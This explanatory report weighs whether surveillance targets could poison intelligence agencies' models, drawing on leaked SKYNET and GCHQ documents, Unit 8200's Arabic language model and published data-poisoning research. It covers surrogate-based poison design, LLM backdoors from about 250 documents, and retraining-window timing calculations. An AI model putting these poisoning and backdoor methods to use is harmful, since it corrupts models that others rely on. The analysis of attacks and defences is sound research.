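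A reader of both presentations would know the source of the data, several of the features, the type of classifier and where the labels came from. That would be enough to build a rough surrogate model if the reader could also get call records for many ordinary Pakistanis. The reader would not know who the seven couriers were, how many extra numbers the team took from reports, whether the model went into regular use, or whether anyone retrained it. The last slide describes the results as preliminary and says that "much remains" to be done.

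The information was also old by the time couriers could read it. Journalists published both presentations on 8 May 2015. The one describing the courier experiment is dated 5 June 2012, almost three years earlier, and some of the sample data in the other is from November 2011.

According to ZME Science, the NSA had been using SKYNET against terrorists since as early as 2007, but the Snowden Archive's record for NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) gives 2012 as the year of creation and does not mention 2007. Many NSA documents of this period cite a classification manual dated January 2007, and somebody may have mistaken that for the date of the programme.

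### How GCHQ got its labels

Boing Boing (2016), a culture and technology site, published two more of Snowden's documents in February 2016, this time from GCHQ. The file, GCHQ's *What's the worst that could happen?* (2016), is named after a short checklist of operational risks but is mostly a 96-page book of data-mining problems. GCHQ wrote the book in September 2011 for mathematicians who were starting to work on its data, so it explains things that insiders would normally take for granted. A poisoner could learn more about labelling from it than from the SKYNET slides.

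According to the book, machine learning from labelled examples had made "surprisingly little impact in GCHQ", mainly because the examples were so hard to produce. Researchers had built classifiers for spam, payphones, hidden messages in images and drug smugglers, but few had gone into operational use. A target who poisoned GCHQ's training data in 2011 would therefore probably have damaged a research project rather than an operational system. Many of the classifiers were random forests, which the NSA had also adopted very early, so an outsider could have guessed the type of model without seeing SKYNET.

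The labelled sets were often small. GCHQ's spam set had 1,809 examples, and its set for classifying websites had 6,705. Only sets that software could label had hundreds of thousands of examples or more. For instance, to train a detector of hidden messages, GCHQ took intercepted images and hid messages in some of them. The book warns that some of the images might already have contained hidden messages, which would cause errors. Someone who really was hiding messages in pictures could therefore have had them labelled clean, like the unidentified courier in the random draw.

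GCHQ also had far more metadata than content. It generally processed content only when it had reason to target someone, and it wanted classifiers that worked on metadata but took their labels from content. This probably gives a target who stages his calls his best chance of poisoning a model. If an analyst listens to the calls and decides that he is harmless, his phone's movements can become a training example of harmless movement, making other phones that move in the same way look more innocent. For this to work, GCHQ must be listening to his line, the analyst must believe the calls, and somebody must use the analyst's verdict for training. The analyst would not be easy to fool, since GCHQ mostly listened to people it already suspected.

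The book proposes ways to train models with few labels. In positive-only learning, the model gets examples of one class and no labels for anything else. GCHQ, for example, had a list of nearly 98,000 payphones but no labels for other numbers. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, typically the ones it is least sure about. This could work against a poisoner, because a phone that behaves half like a courier's is likely to be chosen for a person to examine.

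According to the book, GCHQ's analysts might follow up three leads if one was probably good, but they had little use for a list of three hundred with five good ones. By that standard, a list with even SKYNET's 4,400 false alarms would have been useless, which is presumably why the NSA team also looked at the top 100 and top 500. The most common way to find new targets was still to start from a known person and follow their contacts. GCHQ, like the NSA, had also noticed that taking precautions made people stand out. People who bought separate phones and used them only to call each other formed a small group disconnected from the rest of the phone network.

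Details about which models learn from the material, and how it is labelled, are rare. Parsons, in *GCHQ Covernames/Programs and Suggested Use/Implementation*, lists AWKWARDTURTLE, a system that recommended possible terror suspects based on their web activity. A target could learn from that entry that their browsing might feed a model, but not how the material is labelled.

### A language model trained on intercepted Arabic

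Unit 8200's large language model is the clearest recent case of a model that learns from surveillance. It became public much faster than SKYNET did, partly because the officer in charge, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, talked about it. He told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that his team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the State of Israel had ever had. +972 Magazine and its partners reported on the lecture and on interviews with three security sources in March 2025. Less than a year earlier, the unit had still been training the model.

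The unit wanted intercepted speech because spoken Arabic is scarce on the internet. One source said that a call about coming outside to meet a friend by the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training. The training set contained about 100 billion words. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit also trained the model to recognise military terms that armed groups use.

Palestinians who read this learned several things that SKYNET's couriers could not: what kind of model it was, roughly how much text had gone into it, and that the unit wanted ordinary conversation. They also didn't need to guess how their calls would be labelled, since a language model needs so few labels. But one household makes up as little of the training set as it does of the stored calls. If it spoke 5,000 scripted words on the phone every day for a year, it would produce about 1.8 million words, or 0.002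 per cent of 100 billion. The unit may also have filtered or sampled the calls in ways that nobody has described.

It is also unclear what a poisoned model of this kind would get wrong. The sources expected officers to ask it about specific people, such as whether two men had ever met. To answer reliably, the system would probably have to search the stored calls when asked. If it retrieved a false remark about a meeting, that remark could mislead an officer even if it had never been in the training data.

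The investigation could not establish whether Unit 8200 had deployed the model. The unit was already using smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and to identify people who expressed anger at the occupation, and these models were contributing to arrests. According to +972 Magazine, the unit had not trained them on the collection of millions of conversations that the larger model learned from.

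### Models that only read

A trained language model is a fixed set of numbers called weights. When an analyst uses the model to summarise an intercepted message, the weights do not change. A false message can spoil its own summary, as prompt injection does, but it cannot poison the model unless the model is later trained on it.

Until recently, all the commercial language models on the Pentagon's classified networks could apparently read classified data and answer questions about it, but did not learn from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, gives models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI as examples. It reports that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres in which a company could train a copy of its model on classified material. The Pentagon would keep ownership of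 the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would produce separate versions of the models for military use.

The plan described in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* would, if it goes ahead, create the kind of model that a surveillance target could in principle poison. But the article's examples of training material include surveillance reports, which are analysts' accounts of what targets said. A staged phone call would reach the model only after an analyst had judged it worth reporting and reworded it, so the target would lose control of the exact phrasing that a backdoor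 usually depends on.

Targets can easily find out which companies supply the Pentagon. In May 2026 it named seven whose AI it would deploy on its classified networks (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). Details of what the companies do there are harder to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The contracts dated from July 2025, so they were more than a year old when the public saw them.

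The models can change faster than that. After a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon began removing them from its classified systems. By September 2026, about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other suppliers, an official told DefenseScoop (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If the Pentagon had trained a military version of one of those models on poisoned data, removing the model would have removed the poisoned weights, but the data would have remained and might have been used to train a replacement.

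Intelligence agencies mostly describe using AI to read material. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said tasks that take days or weeks would be done "much faster". +972 Magazine reports that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT to analyse open-source information, and that British agencies are developing their own language models. A target that hears about these tools learns very little about whether its own messages are used to train a model.

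Messages that a model only summarises could also influence the training of a later model. This would happen if analysts corrected the summaries and engineers saved the corrected versions to fine-tune the next model. The analysts' corrections would then serve as labels. The people who wrote the messages would see no difference.

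## How much an attacker loses by not knowing the model or the data

Someone who read the leaked SKYNET slides could have built a rough copy of the NSA's courier model, but could not have checked how closely it matched the original. Researchers can make that comparison because they act as both defender and attacker in the laboratory. They train a model, hide some facts about it from the attacker, and count how often the attack still works. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used small models that classify emails, apps or pictures. None used intercepted communications, so the differences between their results are more informative than the exact percentages.

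### Designing poison on a stand-in

An attacker who can't reach the real model has to guess which features it uses and what type of model it is, then train a surrogate on similar data. To design the poison, the attacker adds a candidate example to the surrogate's training data and works out how the surrogate's answers would change. The attacker then adjusts the example and repeats this until the surrogate makes the desired mistakes. If the real model makes the same mistakes after training on the poison, the attack has transferred.

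Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, wrote the design step as an optimisation problem. For an indiscriminate attack with one poisoned example $x_c$, it is roughly

$$\max_{x_c}\; L(\hat{D}_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \{x_c\},\, w)$$

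The part on the right is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\hat{w}$ that best fit the attacker's training data $\hat{D}_{\text{tr}}$ plus the poison. The part on the left measures how badly the trained surrogate does on separate clean examples, $\hat{D}_{\text{val}}$. The hats mark substitutes that the attacker has to use in place of the real things.

Muñoz-González and colleagues define two kinds of limited knowledge. With surrogate data, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data, so it collects similar data. With a surrogate learner, the attacker knows the features and the training data but not the algorithm, so it trains another model. A surveillance target would usually need surrogates for both the data and the algorithm, and it might not know the features, which both settings assume the attacker knows.

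Muñoz-González and colleagues tested poison designed on surrogate models against detectors for spam and ransomware. Each detector learned from 100 examples, to which the attacker added up to 20 poisoned ones. An attacker who knew both the model and the data, and controlled 15 per cent of the training data, could raise the error rate on spam to 30 per cent for two linear models, which add up weighted features, and to 25 per cent for a small neural network. Poison designed on one linear model did about as much damage to the other. It did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network, and poison designed on the neural network did much less damage to the linear models. But these attackers had the exact training set and could put false labels on their own examples, and a surveillance target has neither advantage.

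### Why an attack works on a model it was not designed for

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer depends on. An attacker improves a poisoned example in small steps. The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which a step would increase the real model's error fastest, and its length gives the rate of increase. The attacker can't calculate $g$ without the real model, and has to use the surrogate's gradient, $\hat{g}$. After a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $\hat{g}$, the real model's error grows by approximately

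$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|\,\|g\|}$$

Here $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge has an $R$ of 1. If the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees off, the step does half as much damage, and at 90 degrees it does none.

The length $\|g\|$ depends on the real model, not the surrogate. Engineers can reduce it through regularisation, a training setting that penalises complicated solutions and so limits the influence of any one example. Transfer also depends on how stable the surrogate is. If training on another sample of the same kind of data would have produced a very different surrogate, the attacker may design poison that exploits a quirk of the sample.

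Demontis and colleagues tested this on models that told handwritten eights from nines. In their evasion experiments, simple surrogates worked well against most other models, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much data as the defender. For poisoning, the surrogate had to match the real model more closely. The best surrogates generally had about the same level of regularisation as the real model, a detail unlikely to appear in leaked slides. A poisoner therefore seems to need to know more about the model than an evader does. In some cases, though, poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the real model, because a smoother surrogate can make effective poison easier to find.

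The digit experiments also tested random forests, the type of model used in SKYNET and many of GCHQ's classifiers, and found them "quite robust to poisoning". The usual method of designing poison needs gradients, which a random forest does not have, so the attacker had to design it on other kinds of model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that models with a lot of capacity can fit a few odd examples without changing their predictions for the rest. This is reassuring for an agency that uses random forests, but the attacks were all indiscriminate. A courier would be more interested in a targeted attack that makes the model misclassify his own phone.

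### Hiding one fact at a time

The most useful experiments for judging what a surveillance target could do are in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018). The researchers separated the attacker's knowledge into features, algorithm and training examples, and also varied which features the attacker could alter. Their attack is targeted, and the attacker does not choose the labels.

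One of the models Suciu and colleagues attacked was a detector of malicious Android apps. It was a linear model with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks to read the phone's contacts. To get one particular malicious app past the detector, the attacker added ten of that app's features to each of up to 425 harmless apps, about 0.5 per cent of the training set, so that the detector would learn to treat those features as harmless. The researchers tried 1,717 such attacks under each condition.

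| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on both the surrogate and the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| The training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| All the training examples, but had 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |
| Nine-tenths of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| All the training examples, but had 8,514 similar ones | 53% | 21% |
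| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |

An attacker who did not know the algorithm had about a third fewer successes, and one who did not have the training examples had about half as many. Not knowing some of the features did far more harm. An attacker who knew 60 per cent of them still had three-quarters fewer successes, probably because the real detector could recognise the malicious app by features that the attacker did not know to disguise.

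The attackers who were missing features also had the most misleading surrogates. With only 20 per cent of the features, the attack worked 79 per cent of the time on the surrogate but 3 per cent of the time on the real detector. An attacker with so few features would have felt more confident than one who knew everything. Attackers can't discover this mistake by testing the poison on the surrogate, because the surrogate is missing the same features.

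Missing facts mattered much less when Suciu and colleagues attacked an image classifier. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time, using 16 poisoned images on average. It succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the attacker's network had too few layers, 62 to 69 per cent when the attacker trained on different images, and 63 to 71 per cent when the attacker could not see the outer part of each picture. Missing pixels probably matter less than missing app permissions because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, whereas one app permission is little help in predicting another. Even the attacker with full knowledge could not predict every result, because the training software processed examples in a slightly different order each time, which changed whether some attacks worked.

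A third experiment showed that a random forest can be vulnerable to a targeted attack. The forest predicted whether an organisation would suffer a data breach. It learned partly from blacklists of internet addresses involved in malicious activity, and the attacker tried to change what appeared on them. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 63 per cent of the time if they could influence many features but only 5 per cent of the time if they could influence few. A courier may control many features, since he decides where his phone goes and whom it calls, but he would still need to know which of his movements and calls the surveillance model uses.

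Suciu and colleagues also checked how often the poisoned apps would get the label that the attack depended on. They built thousands of these apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the malware service. Of these, 11,847 were based on originals that VirusTotal still considered harmless. The service passed 89 per cent of those poisoned apps and flagged the rest. An intelligence analyst who already suspects a caller would presumably be harder to convince.

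### When the real model is a different kind of network

The image results suggest that an attacker loses little when their guess about the network is close. The attacker in that experiment had a slightly shallower or narrower version of the real network. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested worse guesses, and the attacks mostly failed.

One study repeated four published attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to the original ones, and got success rates of 92, 88, 86 and 69 per cent. It then changed one condition at a time. Three of the four attacks fell below 20 per cent when the poison was tested on a different type of network from the one it was designed on. Ordinary training practices also weakened the attacks. When engineers used a common training method and randomly cropped and flipped their images, the 92 per cent attack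 fell to 51 per cent and the 88 per cent attack to 19 per cent. An attacker could easily guess that engineers do this, but the attacks had been developed without taking it into account.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also created a standard test in which the defender takes a network already trained on other images, keeps it fixed, and trains only a final layer on new ones, as engineers often do when they have little data. Of the 2,500 new images, 25 were poison. The best attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the attacker had the defender's exact network, and 8.5 per cent of the time on two networks of other designs. On a second set of images, the success rate fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent.

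The attack alters the poisoned images so that the fixed network's internal representations of them surround its representation of the picture the attacker wants misread. A different network represents the same images differently, so their representations no longer surround the picture's. If the opponent uses a freely available network as the fixed part, an attacker could guess which one, download it and gain nearly full knowledge without a leak.

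Later attacks may lose less. Witches' Brew, one of the newest in the comparison, had an average success rate of 26 per cent across three network designs, all trained from scratch. The other five attacks each had a rate below 3 per cent. Attack methods have presumably improved since 2020, so these percentages may understate what an attacker with little knowledge can do now.

An attack can also fail because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the future input will look like. Some targeted attacks are designed around a single picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped that picture from left to right, the success rate of one such attack fell from 92 per cent to 7 per cent. A militia may know which truck it will drive next month, but it won't know the angle from which a drone will film the truck.

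### RAND's ladder of knowledge

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker, to advise the US military on what to protect. They trained a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time and attacked it with five levels of knowledge.

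| Design of the network | Training data | Trained parameters | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Known | 65 | 8% |
| Known | Known | Unknown | 63 | 10% |
| Known | Unknown | Unknown | 58 | 15% |
| Unknown | Known | Unknown | 57 | 16% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, data or parameters still did 85 per cent as much damage as one who knew all three. On these figures, secrecy would offer a defender very little protection.

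However, this experiment tested evasion, not poisoning, so the attack did not have to survive training. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of thumbnails in ten categories such as cats and ships. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the data set or the design of the experiment explained the result. CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker's own collection will look much like the defender's, so they blurred the attacker's training images to make the two differ more. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. Accuracy this low also leaves little room for differences, since random guessing among ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time.

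Other evasion experiments have found much larger losses. Suciu and colleagues tested a well-known evasion attack on handwritten digits. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, 10 to 20 per cent when the attacker had the wrong network, and 3 to 7 per cent when the attacker couldn't see the edges of the images. Their attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer by changing few pixels, while RAND's could change every pixel and succeeded with any wrong answer. A surveillance target that wants to pass as an ordinary phone user also needs a particular wrong answer, so RAND's results probably understate how much the target would lose by not knowing the model or the data.

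RAND's own field test also shows that full knowledge of a model can be of little use to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues designed patterned patches to stop three known models from detecting a Jeep in aerial video. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell to almost nothing. When they printed the patches, fixed them to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The attacker could not control the drone's altitude.

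### The size of the training set

An attacker may not need to know how much other data is in the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison was only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. So a backdoor may be possible even if one household's scripted calls are a tiny share of the 100 billion words in Unit 8200's training set. But the number 250 applies to one simple backdoor, and Souly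 and colleagues did not test whether that backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The unit would also have to keep the household's calls for training and transcribe the trigger correctly.

### Whether an agency can rely on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general. An intelligence agency that followed it would assume that its enemies know how its models work.

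RAND's advice sounds like the opposite. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US military protect the details of its AI systems and their training data, because an attacker who lacks them needs more resources and achieves less. The agency can follow both recommendations by designing its model to withstand an attacker who knows the details, and keeping them secret anyway. Relying on secrecy alone would go against the first recommendation, and would be unwise given how much the SKYNET slides and the Unit 8200 officer's lecture revealed.

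A trained model also has no obvious equivalent of a key. RAND tested two possibilities. In one, the defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. If an enemy steals the model in use, the defender replaces it with another. But each model is weaker because it learns from less data. With three models, an attacker who knew nothing could reduce the accuracy of any of them to 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on everything. A full-knowledge attack on the single model left 8 per cent. The defender would therefore lose 6 to 8 points all the time to save 2 to 4 points after a theft. Spare models could help against poison if all of it were in one part of the data, but the agency would have to notice the poison before switching.

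The agency could also scramble every input in a secret way before the model receives it. This made attacks much less effective, even when the attacker knew a lot about the model, and the agency could change the scrambling as it would change a key. But shuffling the pixels of the images reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent. An agency that sorts phone records could do something similar, and lose less accuracy, by keeping some of its features secret. Suciu and colleagues think that secret features are the most promising defence for a linear classifier, and report that security companies already use them. Their results suggest that the agency wouldn't need to hide every feature, since hiding 40 per cent defeated most of the attacks on the malware detector.

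In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends encryption and access controls, which keep an attacker from reading the data, along with records of where data came from and digital signatures that reveal tampering. These measures would help a lot against a hacker who alters a stored training set, but much less against a surveillance target, because the agency itself collects the false call. The records would correctly show that the call came from the courier's phone, and the signature would show that nobody had changed it since. The guidance also advises organisations to look for suspicious data before training, which is more relevant here because it does not depend on keeping anyone out.

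Secrecy can also hurt the agency. Cryptographers like Kerckhoffs's principle partly because outsiders can examine a published design and find its flaws. Patrick Ball could criticise the small number of couriers used to train SKYNET only because somebody had leaked the slides. Hiding training data from enemies also hides it from experts like him, and a model trained on seven couriers may be easier to poison than one trained on several hundred.

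### The facts that an attacker misses most

For a classifier that sorts people by their metadata, an attacker probably gains the most from knowing the features. That knowledge made the largest difference in the malware experiment, which resembles such a classifier more than the image experiments do. The comparison is not exact, because SKYNET was a random forest with 80 features, while the malware model was linear and had half a million. The slides listed only some of the 80, so a courier might have copied an ordinary person's travel while unknowingly keeping an unusual pattern of calls. The examples he planted might then have changed nothing, or linked his own habits more closely to couriers.

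To poison an image model, an attacker most needs to know which network the defender started from. Guessing a similar network weakens the attack only a little, but guessing one with a different design can make it fail nine times out of ten. Few surveillance targets could learn from outside an agency which network it started from, although a popular public network would be easier to guess.

The training data is the next most important thing to know. The attacker doesn't need the agency's exact records, but in the malware experiment, an attacker with thousands of similar examples instead succeeded only about half as often. Similar examples are easy to find if the agency trains on public photographs. If it trains on phone records, the attacker needs the records of many people outside the group, which a state can get from its phone companies but a smuggler generally can't. The algorithm is less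 of an obstacle, since only a few are common and a wrong guess reduced the malware attacker's successes by about a third. The total size of the training set may matter least, though this may only be true of simple backdoors in language models.

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, nearly always with the label that the attacker had planned for. A surveillance target first has to get its calls collected, kept and labelled as planned, so its chance of success would probably be lower than the figures for an attacker who lacks only knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the data.

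## When retraining happens, and whether planted data lasts until then

Researchers who test data poisoning can train the model immediately, but a surveillance target makes its false calls when it can and must then wait for the agency to train one. The calls can affect that model only if the agency still has them and considers them recent enough to use. The target's chances depend on how often the agency's engineers train models and how far back their training data goes.

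### Three ways to run a model

If an agency trains a model once and never retrains it, the target's false calls must be in the collection before training starts, because nothing the target says afterwards changes the model. Any poison that gets into the training data stays in the model until the agency stops using the model. SKYNET's courier model may have been trained only once; the leaked slides don't show whether anyone retrained it.

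An agency can also retrain from time to time, such as every few months or whenever the model starts making too many mistakes. A target that misses one round may get poisoned data into the next, but each round may also remove poison that is already in the model. Training from scratch on newer data removes it, but fine-tuning may not.

Poisoned data may influence a model more during retraining than during its first training. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) added 100 poisoned images, each showing a dress with a coat faintly overlaid, to a training set of clothing pictures. They then compared how strongly poisoned and clean pictures pushed the model to change. The poisoned pictures pushed harder in both first training and retraining, but the gap was wider in retraining because the model had already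 learned the clean pictures and had little left to correct. The two cases used different types of model, so the comparison is rough, and a strong push doesn't guarantee that the attack works.

The third option is to update the model continuously, with a small adjustment for each new batch of data. The target then doesn't have to guess a retraining date, since the model may learn from a call within hours. But newer calls gradually overwrite what the model learned from older ones, so the target has to keep supplying poisoned data.

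### Published retraining times

The armed forces have published a few figures, nearly all about recognising objects. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone video, went into use in December 2017. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. General Shanahan, who led the project, said in IBTimes UK that the first five days of a deployment were especially important because a new location might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos. The system learned from analysts' corrections.

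The US Navy has been speeding up retraining for mine-hunting underwater drones through Project AMMO, which it ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, and demonstrated this at an exercise in the fall of 2023. Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, claims a larger reduction in retraining time, from 12 months to 6 days, and says the time to get the new model onto the drones also fell from 6 months to 6 days.

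Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project was expanding beyond mines. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that in 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino for software, intended for the Strait of Hormuz, that should let drones learn about unfamiliar mines in days.

These figures mostly show how quickly engineers can update a model, not how often they do so or how much old data they include. A navy that can retrain in six days might do it only once a year. New enemy tactics do seem to prompt updates, though. Alex Campbell, the Navy's lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, told Latent AI, another contractor, that the AI has to adapt to "constantly changing adversary tactics". An enemy that lays a new kind of mine may therefore prompt retraining, and can expect it soon after the Americans find the mine.

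No agency appears to have published how often it retrains a model trained on intercepts. The Navy's experience is a poor guide to how often that would happen, because material goes out of date at different speeds. People change phones and travel habits within months, but spoken Arabic changes slowly, so Unit 8200 would have less reason to retrain its language model. Unplanned events can also affect when models are replaced. A dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to replace models on a timetable that no outsider could have predicted a year earlier.

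### The chance of hitting a training window

Suppose an agency retrains every $T$ days, each time on the last $W$ days of collection. A group makes false calls for $D$ days without knowing when the next round will be. The round uses at least some of the poison if it comes after the first false call and before the last one drops out of the window, which happens $W$ days after the group stops. A round therefore has to fall within a stretch of $D+W$ days, and the chance of that is

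$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{D+W}{T}\right)$$

If the agency retrains every 180 days on the last 90 days of data, and the group makes false calls for two weeks, the chance that a retraining round uses any of those calls is about 58 per cent. The chance that it uses all 14 days of them is 42 per cent. Even then, the false calls cover at most 16 per cent of the days in the window. That figure applies only to the group's own calls, and the agency will have collected many other people's as well.

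The group also needs the poisoned model to be in use when the group is being hunted. On the day the false calls stop, there is only an 8 per cent chance that the current model has learned from any of them. Counting from the first false call, the chance rises to 58 per cent by day 104, stays there until day 180, and falls to zero by day 284. A group that expects to be hunted next week therefore gains almost nothing, while one that expects it in four months has a better than even chance that at least some of the poison will be in the model by then.

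A group can make up for not knowing the date by continuing for longer.

| False calls last | Chance that a round uses any of them | Most of the window they can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 58% | 16% |
| 45 days | 75% | 50% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% |

A group that plants poisoned data for 90 days can be sure that a retraining round will use some of it, but with unlucky timing only a day or two of that data might fall within the window. To be sure of filling a whole window, the group would have to continue for 270 days, three times the 90 days it would need if it knew the retraining date.

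This assumes the agency retrains at regular intervals. If the rounds came at random, with an average of 180 days between them, two weeks of false calls would have a 44 per cent chance of lasting until a round, and no fixed period of calling would guarantee it. A labelling delay matters less. If engineers leave out the latest month because nobody has transcribed it yet, the chance stays the same and the poison takes effect a month later.

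The length of the window matters a great deal. XKEYSCORE typically kept the content of messages for only a few days. If an agency trained on a three-day store like that every 180 days, two weeks of poison would have about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the training set. An agency that keeps everything and trains on all of it will use the poison in the next round, whatever the date. But two weeks is less than 1 per cent of a training set that covers five years of calls, and the share shrinks with every later round. This dilution might do little to weaken the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, because the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

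Frequent retraining also means the group doesn't need to know the retraining date. If an agency retrained every six days on the last 90 days of data, two weeks of poisoned data would reach about 17 models in a row. It would drop out of the training data about three months after the group stopped planting it. Under the slower schedule, the group might miss the training window altogether, but if it succeeded, the agency would use the poisoned model for six months.

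### Wikipedia's published timetable

Poisoning is much easier when the date is public. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied Wikipedia, a common source of training text for language models. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on downloaded copies of the whole site rather than the live version. Wikipedia makes these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, so a false edit only has to survive until Wikipedia copies the article.

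Copying the English edition takes nearly a day, and Wikipedia goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used records of earlier copies to predict when the copying would reach each article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty in the records, they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour, and found that about 32 per cent of reversals take more than an hour.

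From this they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these levels. Even so, other poisoning experiments have succeeded with a much smaller share.

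Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours, this would protect about 89.5 per cent of them from a single badly timed edit. It could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, about both ideas. Its researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to how articles are copied.

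The same paper describes a second attack that doesn't depend on the date. Many image datasets contain only links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites. If a website's owner lets its address expire, somebody else can buy it and supply different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of two large datasets for $60 a year. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the pictures, because they stay in place as long as he keeps paying for the address. A militia that kept up false calls for nine months would be using much the same method at far greater expense.

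In response to this attack, six of the datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that developers can discard any that have changed. The check also rejects pictures that websites have only resized or re-encoded. When the researchers downloaded an older dataset of 3.3 million pictures again, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints, mostly for this reason.

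An agency that trains on public datasets could be open to either attack. With intercepts, nobody deletes a false call after a few minutes, so the caller doesn't need to predict the hour of training. But the agency publishes no timetable from which he could work out even the month.

### How early and how long

Defenders can also use time to limit what a poisoner achieves. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by how long before the end of data collection it starts (its "earliness") and how long it lasts. They argue that these are better measures than the amount of poison when an attacker can easily make more. Their method relies on the attacker being unable to backdate data, which is true of phone calls because the network or the agency records the time.

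Researchers tested a simple defence on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. Every month, they trained a new model on that month's headlines alone and kept the earlier models. The latest 24 models then voted on which of 41 sections each headline came from. An attack that started ten months ago can have affected at most ten of those models, however many false headlines the attacker planted, so if the other 14 agree on the right answer, they win the vote.

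Wang and Feizi prove that, for what they call a sizable share of headlines, poisoning could not have changed the model's answer if the attack started within the last 8 to 11 months or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The second limit is lower because an attacker restricted only in duration can choose which months to poison. Both limits are guarantees for the defender, so an attacker who exceeds them might still fail.

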